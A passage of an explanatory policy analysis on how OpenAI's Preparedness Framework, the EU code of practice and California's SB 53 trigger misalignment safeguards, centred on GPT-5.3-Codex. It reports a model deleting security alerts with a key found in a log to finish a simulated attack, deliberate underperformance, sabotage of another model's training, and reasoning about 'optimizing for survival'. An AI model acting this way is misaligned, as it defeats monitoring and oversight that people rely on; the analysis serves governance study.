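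Both sides could cite the same table in OpenAI's 2025 framework. The column listing safeguards for High hacking ability requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, without mentioning autonomy. But in the column describing the risk, OpenAI warns that a model with both hacking ability and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxing and monitoring. If that warning is the only reason for the misalignment safeguards, OpenAI's reading makes sense.

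The Midas Project's reading fits the rest of the document better. Elsewhere, OpenAI proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in a tracked category. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would add little to that proposal.

The practical difference may be smaller than it looks. One of the five claims OpenAI accepts as a safeguard against misalignment is that the model lacks autonomous capability. Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have tried to meet the requirement by arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to cause severe harm. But it would have had to present that argument and its evidence in a safeguards report, instead of treating the requirement as not yet triggered.

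Such an argument would have been difficult to make. OpenAI told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in its proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, particularly since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

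The technical evidence was mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed 80% of the scenarios in the company's simulated networks, up from 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. A pass meant at least one success in 16 attempts. In one scenario, the model set off too many security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then completed the attack. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges the security company Irregular designed to test planning and recovery in multi-stage attacks.

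Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, also examined GPT-5.3-Codex. When instructed to sabotage another model's training, it scored 0.88 out of 1, using the best of ten attempts at each task, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo cautioned that these gains might weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's lack of capability. However, the sabotage tasks were short and did not test whether the model could hide its work from a realistic monitoring system. Apollo found low rates of covert deception overall, although the model sometimes underperformed on purpose and sometimes reasoned about "optimizing for survival".

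OpenAI was more cautious about misuse than about misalignment in this case. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for hacking, but it added the safeguards against malicious users because it could not rule that out. For long-range autonomy, it relied on its tests, which had not shown the ability. If it had applied the "cannot rule out" standard to both, it would have found it much harder to explain why misalignment safeguards were unnecessary.

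The dispute resumed after the Hugging Face breach. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, Nolan (2026) quoted the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who said the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. The model's agents had worked for days without human direction, so the case for requiring misalignment safeguards was now strong even on OpenAI's reading.

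Several experts went further and argued that the models might have reached Critical for cybersecurity. Under the framework, OpenAI was then supposed to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading supported this rating but saw room for dispute, because the definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the breach qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report after its review. In September, it announced that Astra was the first model to be designated Critical, so it had evidently not given that rating to either model involved in the breach.

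This history is a reason to be cautious about triggers that require two findings at once, because such a trigger is only as reliable as the weaker of the two measurements. OpenAI had several tests of hacking ability but only proxies for long-range autonomy, so the safeguards against a misaligned model depended on the ability it could measure less well.

### What European and Californian rules require

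The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control separately from misuse. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model policy that draws mainly on the code, lists four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, cyber offence and loss of control. Cyber offence includes making attacks easier for malicious actors. Loss of control may arise from misalignment, self-replication, deception or resistance to goal changes. Misuse therefore falls under several of these categories instead of having its own.

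In METR's example, a developer always assesses all four risks, so it considers loss of control even without a finding of high autonomy. For each risk, it must define tiers based on the model's abilities, including at least one tier beyond what its models can currently do. METR notes that the code does not prescribe the tiers or their safeguards. A developer could use one autonomy result in its analysis of both cyber offence and loss of control, but under the code that result would not automatically create duties for both.

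METR's example also includes triggers that do not depend on a test score. The developer runs quick evaluations whenever the effective computing power behind a model doubles. It also runs them before giving more teams access, adding new tools or using the model to run significant internal operations. In the placement example, a rule like this would have prompted a new assessment when the company widened its agents' access.

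California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) leaves even more to the developer. According to Nolan, it requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about their compliance. Violations can lead to fines in the millions of dollars. The law does not specify the trigger for safeguards, but a company that promises a single finding will trigger both sets can be held to that promise. This is why the meaning of one table in OpenAI's framework became a legal question. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

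The governance framework that OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to comply with both sets of rules has separate tiers for cyber offence and loss of control. The highest tier for cyber offence uses almost the same words as OpenAI's Critical threshold and includes attacks "without human intervention". A model that reaches this tier does not automatically move up a tier for loss of control, where the tiers also depend on the model's ability to deceive.

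The definitions overlap more than the tiers do. OpenAI counts autonomous conduct as loss of control if it would be extortion when done by a human. Read literally, this includes an agent that extorts clinics, even when it follows the instructions of a criminal who can switch it off. A regulator could therefore treat the same attack as both cyber offence and loss of control.

But for the tiers in this document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that bring the risk down to an acceptable level, rather than particular safeguards. A watchdog would probably find it harder to show that OpenAI had broken this promise than that it had skipped a safeguard listed in the *Preparedness Framework*.
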